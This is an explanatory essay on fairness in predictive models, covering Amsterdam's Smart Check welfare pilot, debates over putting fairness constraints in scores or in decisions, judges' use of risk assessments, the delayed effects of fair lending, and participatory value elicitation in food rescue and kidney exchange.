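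Predicting cost made some sense, because saving money was one of the programme's aims and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted it. The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure, since a hospital can record only the illnesses that somebody diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates their needs, as cost does. Blood tests are less exposed to this problem, which is part of why they are useful. But the hospital wants to find the patients who would benefit from extra nurses, and it assumes that these are the sickest ones. A constraint on the model can't check that assumption, because the records don't show how the same patient would have fared both with and without the programme.

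### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for checking welfare applications faced sampling error, a changing pool of applicants and a doubtful target all at once. The city began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019. Dutch officials had reason to be careful because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The scandal brought the government down in 2021, as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts.

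In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to use the model for the first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people in debt collection.

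The city chose a type of additive model that people can inspect. The model used 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcode. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

Both the target and the training sample caused problems. The model was trained to predict whether staff had labelled an application "worth investigating", and the city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, audited the system with the city's cooperation. According to its *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", while caseworkers in practice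 flagged only about 7% of people.

Officials also had to choose a definition of fairness. They decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of each group, reasoning that a needless investigation harms the person investigated and the city should spread that burden evenly. The journalists' figures for the first model show how much this choice mattered.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
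| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure the model was harder on Dutch applicants, and by the others it was harder on everyone else.

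The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model did not use nationality or gender, but by the city's measure it was still about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

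To correct the model, the city gave some training cases more weight than others. If 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western ones are labelled "worth investigating", the analyst can count each labelled non-Western case as 0.83 of a case and each labelled Western case as 1.25, and do the reverse for the unlabelled cases. Both groups then have a rate of 50%, and facts that merely indicate nationality become less useful for predicting the label. In Amsterdam this almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. It did not help men, and Lighthouse Reports found that it widened a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

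In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, and picked out applications better than staff could. Both claims were about earlier data, and the entry gave no margin of error for them.

Critics objected before the pilot began. The Participation Council, a 15-member body that represents benefit recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. In March 2022 it called for an end to the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone was disproportionate. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* credits the council with "valuable input" but doesn't mention that it wanted the project stopped. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally,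 warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women. He also doubted whether a government may judge citizens by such predictions at all, a question no bias test could settle.

The live pilot in mid-2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved attention. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

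Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a cut-off that was too low, as one would expect after training on a sample where over half the cases were worth investigating. Raising the cut-off would have fixed that. The reversal is harder to explain, though the applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021, and chance may have played a part. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, or 10%. A rate 22% higher for women means about 98 women were wrongly flagged, and a difference that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be a poor explanation. Either way, the pilot was too small to give much reassurance. With 800 people in each group, the Hoeffding margin is 0.096, so the city could hardly have certified any limit on the gap below 10 percentage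 points.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" establish that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in late November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify such a biased system. In effect, he applied the Seldonian rule that a model that can't pass its test isn't used, although the city had not set the test or the required confidence in advance. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

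The Seldonian insulin algorithm kept the existing treatment whenever it couldn't show that a new one was safe. Amsterdam similarly went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that returning to them was also a decision, and that many of de Zwart's criticisms apply to the caseworkers too. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on low benefits and burdensome paperwork instead. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare and haven't applied. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

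## Whether the constraint belongs in the score or in the decision

Amsterdam tried to make Smart Check fairer by reweighting its training cases, which changed the scores. The city could instead have trained the most accurate model possible and then set a higher cut-off for applicants with a non-Western nationality. Several economists and computer scientists think ethical aims should normally shape the decision rather than the score. They reason that a prediction should be as accurate as possible, and that ethics concerns what people do with it.

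A lender that calculates its own scores and makes its own decisions can put the constraint in either place and lend to the same people. Suppose it refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is 10% or more, and wants to be more lenient with applicants under 30. It can subtract 2 percentage points from their scores or raise their cut-off to 12%. But if it changes the scores, a young applicant with a true risk of 11% has 9% in her file, and any other calculation that uses the file, such as how much money to set aside for bad debts, will be wrong.

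### The argument for an untouched score

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a preference for fairness can change how a decision-maker uses a prediction function but should not change the function. The same four researchers developed the argument in a later paper. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, imagine a planner who has a limited number of places to give out and wants to maximise

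Σ ψ(g) × θ(g, w) × t(g, w) × P(g, w).

The sum runs over every combination of group g and other characteristics w. P is the share of the population with that combination, t is their chance of getting a place, and θ is their expected outcome, such as the chance that they repay a loan. The weight ψ is how much the planner values a good outcome for each group. If ψ is 1.2 for a disadvantaged group and 1 for everyone else, a disadvantaged applicant with a 75% chance of repaying counts as 0.90 and goes ahead of an applicant outside the group with an 85% chance. The planner's concern for the group enters only through ψ, and changing ψ doesn't change θ.

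Suppose a lender has 100 young applicants. Half have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 50% chance, and only their rent records distinguish the two halves. If the lender makes 50 loans to this group, about 45 borrowers repay when it uses the rent records and about 35 when it ignores them. A lender that cares more about the young might make 60 loans to the group, but it still has no reason to ignore the rent records when choosing the borrowers.

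Rambachan and colleagues find that this holds even when the recorded outcomes are biased, provided the records contain some information about the outcome that matters. But their planner has beliefs about how the records relate to that outcome, and so can allow for the bias. A hospital can't if it doesn't realise that its cost records understate Black patients' needs.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied courts that decide whom to detain before trial. They write the value of a decision rule as the average of

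d × (p − c),

where d is 1 if the court detains the defendant and 0 otherwise, p is the chance that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the cost of detaining someone, measured against the benefit of preventing a crime. Detaining a person adds p − c, so without any further constraint the court should detain everyone whose p exceeds c, whatever their group. If the court must also equalise detention rates or false positive rates, the best rule still ranks people by p within each group, and only the cut-offs differ.

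The proof for false positive rates works by exchanging defendants. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 10% risk and releases others in the same group with a 50% risk. Releasing those ten removes nine expected false positives. The court can then detain 18 of the riskier people without raising the false positive rate, preventing nine expected crimes instead of one.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the drawbacks of such constraints using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. In every scenario, the court detains 30% of defendants. "Low risk" defendants are those the court would release if it considered only public safety.

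| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

Without a constraint, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the figures would be 32% and 14%. The estimates use arrests to measure crime and assume that detaining any defendant does the same harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm, which could justify separate cut-offs.

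Their general formula for a cut-off shows where such concerns would enter:

t = (b₀₀ + c₁₀) / (b₀₀ + b₁₁ + c₀₁ + c₁₀).

For a lender, b₀₀ is the benefit of approving a good borrower, c₁₀ the cost of refusing one, c₀₁ the cost of approving a defaulter, and b₁₁ the benefit of refusing one. If a repaid loan earns 1, a default loses 9, and the other two terms are zero, t is 1/10. If the lender also counts a harm of 0.5 to every good borrower it refuses, t rises to 1.5/10.5, or about 14%, while its estimates of default stay the same.

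The two groups of researchers agree about the score but not entirely about the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly allow different cut-offs for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel usually favour one cut-off for everyone, so that a decision-maker treats equally risky people alike. They also see a less accurate score as a source of unfairness. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who used one cut-off for these scores would detain some women while releasing riskier men. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

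In the 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel, with three co-authors, extend the criticism to most formal fairness constraints. They prove that these constraints almost always lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other available policy is better by every measure of value they consider. The college in the earlier example, which admits students by lottery, is an extreme case.

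These results all concern aims that can be stated as preferences about outcomes. A lender may instead think it wrong to hold a father's convictions against his son. No weight ψ on the son's repayments expresses that aim, because the lender would object to counting the convictions against him even if he got the loan. The lender could keep the accurate score and ignore the convictions when deciding, but it would first have to work out what the score would have been without them. So a duty about which facts may count against someone has to apply to the score or to a corrected copy of it.

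### What accuracy leaves open

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't keep values out of their conclusions. Evidence is never complete, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and Rudner says, as quoted by the Prindle Institute, that this depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. For example, a scientist should demand more evidence before declaring a drug safe than before declaring a belt buckle well made.

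Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A lender's score looks like such a report. But Rudner had anticipated this reply and pointed out that settling on a probability also means accepting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

For a predictive model, the problem appears in the choice of loss. Suppose half of all applicants have a true default risk of 0.02 and the other half 0.50, and the analyst has two imperfect models. The analyst could use squared error or log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The last two columns show how far each model's average loss is above that of a perfect set of scores.

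| Model | Score at true risk 0.02 | Score at true risk 0.50 | Extra squared loss | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.0008 | 0.0094 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.0041 | 0.0082 |

Model A scores better under squared loss, and model B scores better under log loss because log loss penalises errors about small risks more heavily. A lender with a 5% cut-off would refuse every applicant if it used A, but approve the safe half if it used B. An analyst told only to be accurate could defend either model.

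Someone who wants to keep ethics out of the score can answer that the problem shrinks as data accumulate. With enough records and a flexible enough model, both losses lead to the true risks, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume are known in their theorem. The analyst could also choose the loss that best suits the lender's cut-off. This is sensible, but the analyst then can't finish the score until someone has considered how serious each kind of mistake is.

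Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, objects to the assumption that values influence only the data and the decisions, because it overlooks value-laden choices in the program's design. *Inductive Risk*, however, warns that using social values to manage the risk of error invites wishful thinking and weakens the justification of scientific conclusions. That worry is serious when an analyst adjusts an estimate because its result is unwelcome, but less so when she chooses a loss function in advance and accepts whatever scores it produces. The argument from inductive risk shows that a score reflects judgements about how bad different errors are, but it gives little support for altering scores until two groups have equal approval rates.

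### Whether a prediction can wrong someone

A more direct challenge comes from philosophers who think a belief can itself wrong the person it concerns. Suppose nearly all the Black men at a formal dinner are waiters, and a guest concludes that a Black man by the door is one too, when he is actually another guest. Many people would say she has wronged him, even if she never acts on her belief.

Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, distinguishes two ideas behind such cases. Moral encroachment is the view that morality affects whether a belief is justified. On a common version, the guest needs stronger evidence about the man than she would about the weather, because a mistake about him would be a moral injury. Doxastic wronging is the view that people can wrong each other by what they believe, because beliefs are part of how they relate to one another.

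Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, explain why it is puzzling that a belief could wrong someone. Moral considerations don't make a belief more or less likely to be true, so they seem to be the wrong kind of reason for holding or dropping it. And if the evidence already counts against the belief, the moral reasons seem redundant. They still think beliefs can wrong people, and point to the expectations people have about how others will think of them. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects the idea, but accepts that some related ideas may still be right.

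Moral encroachment doesn't apply well to a score. The dinner guest believes outright that the man is a waiter, whereas a score that puts the probability of default at 0.9 leaves open that the applicant will repay. On this view, it may be wrong for a loan officer to go from 0.9 to believing "she won't pay us back", but that step comes after the score, so restricting it restricts the decision, or at least the thinking that leads to it.

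Doxastic wronging is harder to set aside. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that COMPAS may commit this kind of wrong, or something analogous, by generating a prediction about a defendant, in addition to any harm from the sentence. Courts read these predictions, which weakens the objection that software has no relationships with defendants and that a number nobody reads insults no one. A man who went to jail partly because of a risk assessment told The Intercept (2020) that he felt he "was being convicted before even being convicted". His complaint could be about the score, the detention or both, and even he would find it hard to say how much was about each.

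Even someone who accepts doxastic wronging, the idea that beliefs can wrong people, might not want a less accurate score. On one version of the view, a belief wrongs someone only when it is false and diminishes that person. A more accurate model would then usually lead to fewer wrongs. The view would count against a score that is right on average but wrong about a particular loan applicant, and the best remedy would be to find out more about her.

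### When the score leaves its designer's hands

The advice to put ethical constraints in the decision applies only when the decision is separate from the score. If an insurer charges each customer their predicted claims plus a fixed margin, the score is practically the price, and a ban on pricing by sex has to constrain both.

A score can also change the outcome it predicts. *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the example of a video platform that puts a video near the top because it predicts a long watch time, which makes people more likely to watch it. The same can happen when a lender charges riskier borrowers more interest. Suppose that if it scores a type of borrower at 0.20, the high interest leads 20% of them to default, and if it scores them at 0.10, the lower interest leads 10% to default. Either score is accurate once the lender uses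 it, so accuracy can't determine which one to give.

In other cases, someone else makes the decision. A vendor that sells scores to courts can't control how judges use them, so it may want to build its ethical aims into the scores. In *Algorithmic Social Engineering*, Cowgill and Stevenson (2020) argue that this makes the predictions less informative and can lead users to ignore them. Suppose a vendor lowers young defendants' scores by ten points to encourage leniency. A judge who knows this adds the points back, but one who suspects an adjustment of unknown size can't tell how risky any young defendant is and may stop looking at the score. In an appendix, Cowgill and Stevenson make an exception for corrections that improve accuracy. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a model trained on arrests will overstate that group's risk, and correcting the error helps every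 judge.

Rambachan and colleagues consider a regulator who faces private firms, some of which want to discriminate. Without algorithms, letting a firm consider more facts about applicants improves its predictions but also gives it more pretexts for rejecting people. If firms use algorithms and fully disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, the regulator can let the algorithms use any predictive fact and require firms with the same prediction function to make the same decisions. In their theoretical model, this eliminates discrimination. The result assumes that everyone agrees on which outcome to predict, and that the groups do not differ on average once the algorithm accounts for the recorded facts. If the regulator can't see a firm's cut-offs, it loses this benefit, and banning certain inputs may be the best it can do.

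### Judges with risk scores

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in felony sentencing in the early 2000s to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail and prison and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges kept the final say. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just on either side of the cut-offs, who were nearly identical except in what the guidelines recommended. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified to be recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the scores influenced judges, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people the guidelines recommended for diversion.

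Stevenson and Doleac estimated the policy's overall effect by comparing offenders it covered with offenders it did not, before and after the change. Judges sentenced high scorers more harshly and low scorers more leniently, so total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same. If the scores had helped judges pick out the riskiest people, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration.

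Part of the explanation is that judges had an aim the score left out. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges traditionally treat young defendants leniently because they consider them less to blame. Relative to older defendants, adopting the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

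The score estimated risk and the judge weighed that risk against blame, which is roughly the division of labour that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation suggesting that letting an algorithm decide pretrial detention could cut crime by up to 24% without detaining more people. Such forecasts look too optimistic if judges made some of the supposed mistakes because they were pursuing a different aim.

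But judges can use their freedom to be lenient unevenly. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

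Kentucky's courts have used risk scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's account of research by the economist Alex Albright. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from lower-risk defendants. Albright compared cases on either side of the cut-off for this recommendation, before and after it began. Because the scores already existed, the comparison separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the prediction. The recommendation increased bail without a money requirement by 50%. Albright's explanation is that a mistake harms a judge less when the official advice was to release the defendant. Judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

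*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

These studies suggest a compromise for a designer who doesn't make the final decision. The designer can keep the score as accurate as possible and put the ethical aim in a published recommendation, such as "release without bail below this level" or "treat youth as a reason for leniency". Judges can then see both, and an auditor can count how often they depart from the recommendation for each group. Kentucky's results suggest that this audit is needed, because a lenient default alone did not produce equal leniency there.

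### How a loan changes the next score

A constraint on decisions can still backfire if those decisions change people's lives in ways the constraint ignores. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of one round of lending to examine this. Borrowers who repay see their credit scores rise, and borrowers who default see them fall. If ρ(x) is the chance that someone with score x repays, a loan changes that person's score on average by

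Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the penalty for default. The change in a group's mean score is the sum over all scores of

(share of the group with score x) × (chance that the lender approves them) × Δ(x).

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 100. Borrowers then gain on average if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits on average only if the chance is above 80%. The lender has 1,000 applicants in two groups.

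| Chance of repaying | Group A (100 people) | Group B (900 people) | Average change in a borrower's score | Lender's average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 630 | +35 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 0 | +5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 270 | −25 | −1.5 |

A lender free to maximise profit approves only people with a 0.9 chance of repaying, who make up 10% of A and 70% of B. A's mean score rises by 10 × 35 / 100, or 3.5 points.

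Now suppose the law requires equal approval rates. The lender would lose many profitable loans by cutting B's rate, so it keeps that rate at 70% and raises A's to match. It must then lend to 30 people in A who have only an even chance of repaying. Group A gets seven times as many loans, but 25 of its 70 borrowers default and the group's mean credit score falls by 2.5 points.

| Policy | A's approval rate | B's approval rate | Change in A's mean score | Lender's profit |
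|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 10% | 70% | +3.5 | 320 |
| Equal approval rates | 70% | 70% | −2.5 | 260 |
| Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 77% | 70% | −4.2 | 250 |
| Best for A's mean score | 40% | 70% | +5.0 | 305 |

The result depends heavily on the sizes of the groups. If B had only 200 members, the lender would lose too much on A's weakest applicants to justify a common rate of 70%. It would choose 40% for both groups, and A's mean score would rise by 5 points, more than it would without the rule. Liu and colleagues prove that both outcomes are possible in general and that equal approval rates cause harm when the disadvantaged group is small enough. They also find cases where equalising approval among people who would repay helps a group that equal approval rates would harm. This is the reverse of the order in the table.

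The example assumes that the lender is stricter than the borrowers' own interests require, which is why maximising profit never lowers A's mean score. A lender that makes money from late fees or seized collateral might profit from loans that ruin people, so the unconstrained policy could do harm too. The example also assumes that the lender estimates risk correctly. If the 60 people in A with an estimated repayment chance of 0.5 actually repay 70% of the time, equal approval rates raise A's mean score by 6.5 points. Liu and colleagues show more generally that when a lender underestimates a disadvantaged group's chance of repaying, fairness constraints are more likely to help that group.

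They also assume that a refusal changes nothing. A refusal barely changes a credit score, but it may leave an applicant unable to buy the car she needs for work. If each refusal did as much harm as losing 10 points, maximum profit and equal approval rates would be equally bad for A, with an average loss of 5.5. If refusals did more harm than that, equal approval rates would be better for A. So whether equal approval rates hurt the people they favour depends on how much a loan is worth to someone who may not repay it.

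Liu and colleagues tested the model on credit scores from 2003, and the results matched their predictions. The scores were real, but the researchers used assumed formulas for how lending would change them. Replacing the constraint with a penalty led to the same kinds of outcome.

Their alternative is to maximise the disadvantaged group's improvement while limiting lost profit. In the example, approving 40% of A does the most good and costs the lender 15 units of profit, whereas equal approval rates would cost 60. This policy leaves the repayment estimates unchanged and applies the ethical aim to the decision, as Kleinberg and colleagues would advise. But it also requires predicting how a loan affects the borrower. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list the gap between prediction and intervention as a recurring shortcoming of decisions based on predictions, because good predictions may not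 lead to good decisions.

*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes two one-step models by other researchers. In one, selecting people changes their group's later qualifications. In the other, customers from a badly served group leave, so the group shrinks.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes an algorithm that accounts for later effects during training. It uses records of how an earlier model's predictions eventually affected each person, and looks for an accurate new model that satisfies g(θ) ≤ 0, where θ is the model's parameters and g measures delayed harm. A lender could set g to the expected fall in young borrowers' credit scores. But the lender's records only show how loans affected people it approved, and a more generous policy would also reach people it has always refused.

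## Whose values a constrained model reflects

Suppose two lenders use the same credit model. It gives applicants aged 62 or over at least as many points for age as any younger group gets, as federal rules in the United States require. The first lender's owners think it wrong to hold old age against anyone, and would keep the rule if Congress repealed it. The second lender's owners think the rule is silly and follow it only to avoid penalties. Both lenders would give the same 70-year-old the same score, and an auditor couldn't tell from the formulas which owners held which view.

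Saying that the model reflects a lender's values could mean that those values caused its features, that its behaviour fits the lender's principles, or that the lender endorses it. All three are true of the first lender, although the law would have produced the same rule without the owners' convictions. The second lender's rule came from the values of legislators and regulators. Whether a model fits someone's principles doesn't depend on whose values produced it. The second lender's model perfectly fits the first lender's principles and those of many people who have never heard of either company.

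A third lender believes that nobody should be judged by age, so it removes age from the inputs. As in the earlier example, a 50-year-old with a short credit history then gets a worse score, because most applicants with short histories are young. The lender's values led to the constraint, but the model doesn't fit them. The lender sincerely endorses the statement "our model does not use age" but might be dismayed to learn how the model treats credit history.

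| Lender | Did its values cause the rule? | Does the model fit its principles? | Does it endorse the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts from conviction | Yes, though the law would have been enough | Yes | Yes |
| Acts from legal duty | No | No | No, it only complies |
| Sincere, with a badly written rule | Yes | No | Only until it sees the results |

An applicant today has most reason to care about fit, because it determines her score. The lender's motives matter more when the law changes. A lender that looked for models with smaller gaps between groups only because federal regulators penalised large ones lost much of its reason to do so in July 2026, when the effects test was removed from the credit rules. If it still looks for them, it may be acting from conviction or from concern about New Jersey law.

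### What a constraint leaves to other people

Even a lender that acts from conviction can't claim that the model reflects only its ethics. Suppose a scorecard assigns a whole number of points from −5 to 5 to each of missed payments, postcode and short credit history, with a higher total meaning higher risk. There are 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible scorecards. A rule that missed payments can never get negative points leaves 726 of them. Adding a rule that limits postcode to between −1 and 1 point still leaves 198.

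The lender's ethical rules don't distinguish among those 198. Training picks one, using a loss that statisticians devised and records of the loans that earlier loan officers chose to make. Somebody also defined the target by deciding how late a payment must be to count as a default. If a hospital had bought the patient software studied by Obermeyer and colleagues and insisted on calibration for both Black and white patients, the model would have combined the hospital's concern for equality with the insurance industry's habit of measuring need by cost.

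The argument is sound, but it would apply to almost anything an organisation does. A company's pension scheme, for example, doesn't express only its directors' ethics either. The argument matters most where other people's choices affect the results more than the constraint does, and an analyst can test this by changing one thing at a time. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the target, which the hospitals hadn't chosen, the Black share of the highest-scoring patients nearly doubled.

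None of this excuses the hospital or the lender, because an organisation is responsible for the models it adopts. The definition of accountability in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) supports this. One party is accountable to another if it must justify its conduct to them and may face a sanction if they find the justification inadequate. A bank therefore owes a refused applicant a defence of the whole model, including the parts it bought. Binns suggests that if the bank can say only that a neural network produced the result, people may decide that its justification fails by default.

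The patient software shows that this reply establishes who is responsible for a model, but not whose values the model expresses. The hospital is responsible for using the software and for not comparing the scores with blood tests the hospital already had. But it would be unfair to infer that the hospital believed white patients deserved help sooner. That inference would be much fairer if the hospital had read the study and kept the software unchanged. Adopting a model comes close to endorsing it when the organisation knows what the model does and could use another. A national bank usually meets both conditions better than a small credit union that can afford only one vendor.

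### Food donations in Pittsburgh

A decision-maker could invite the people a model affects to make some of the choices that shape it. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations that feed people. Staff had been choosing the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread food more evenly without sending drivers too far.

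The researchers recruited 23 participants from the staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, counting a couple who took part together as one. The process had four steps, spread over a year.

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and said which should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, size, poverty rate, weeks since their last donation and a few other facts.
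2. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of those facts to each person's choices. Participants who wanted to could also write their own scoring rules, and later chose whichever version represented them better.
3. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients. With m recipients, the one in position k got m − k points from that model.
4. The system added up the points and showed the top twelve recipients to a staff member, who made the decision.

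All but one of the participants thought some groups' votes should count for more. On average they gave staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. There were three staff members and six donors, so each staff member's model had about eight times the weight of a donor's.

Lee and colleagues simulated the participants' algorithm on 1,760 past donations. On an inequality scale from 0, where every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, where one gets them all, the staff's choices scored 68 and the algorithm's 42. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% rather than 18.3%, and shortened the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Choosing recipients at random scored 32 on inequality, so much of the improvement in equality could have come from not relying on the staff's memory. But random choice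 would not have favoured poorer areas. A simulation also can't include recipients who turn a donation down.

The values people expressed depended partly on how the researchers asked for them. When one staff member answered questions about pairs, she emphasised travel time because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. When she wrote rules, she emphasised poverty and income. She chose the model built from her answers because she found it more realistic. Another participant chose his written rules because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions, although the rules predicted only 76% of his own answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes the preferences people reveal in their choices from their ideal preferences and their values, and the two participants made different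 choices about which of these should represent them.

The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Only 15 participants completed every individual session, and all but one of the people who took part were white.

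When the paper appeared, the system had yet to be used in practice. The charity's software platform later introduced Suggested Nonprofits, a tool that grew out of research with Lee. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, the tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. The article doesn't mention any voting by participants' models. The tool also leaves out data on local food insecurity, because those data have geographical gaps. One volunteer in the original study had complained that the staff's models gave too little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which are roughly the considerations the tool dropped.

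Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms* that organisations in the lowest quarter for donations have doubled their number of donations since the tool was introduced. Some of these organisations would probably have seen an increase anyway, because groups chosen for unusually low figures tend to have higher ones later. Staff still make the final decision.

### Kidney priorities from a survey

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them trade donors. Software looks for the set of trades that gives the most transplants, and when several sets tie, it picks one for reasons unrelated to the patients. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) instead used the judgements of members of the public with no direct stake in the decision to break those ties.

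In the first survey, 100 paid online workers each named four facts about patients that a kidney policy should consider and four that it should not. Age was the most popular, with 80 for and 10 against, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. In the second survey, 289 other workers chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These traits give eight kinds of patient, and every worker judged all 28 possible pairs.

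The researchers gave each kind of patient a score p so that the chance of a respondent choosing patient i over patient j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The young, healthy, light drinker scored 1, the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and the old heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003. These scores measure how widely people agree, not how much they think is at stake. If 99 of 100 people would give a kidney to one patient over another, the formula makes the first patient's score 99 times the second's, even if all 99 had only a slight preference. Freedman and colleagues make a similar point. They also never let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because their survey hadn't asked anyone to choose between different numbers of patients.

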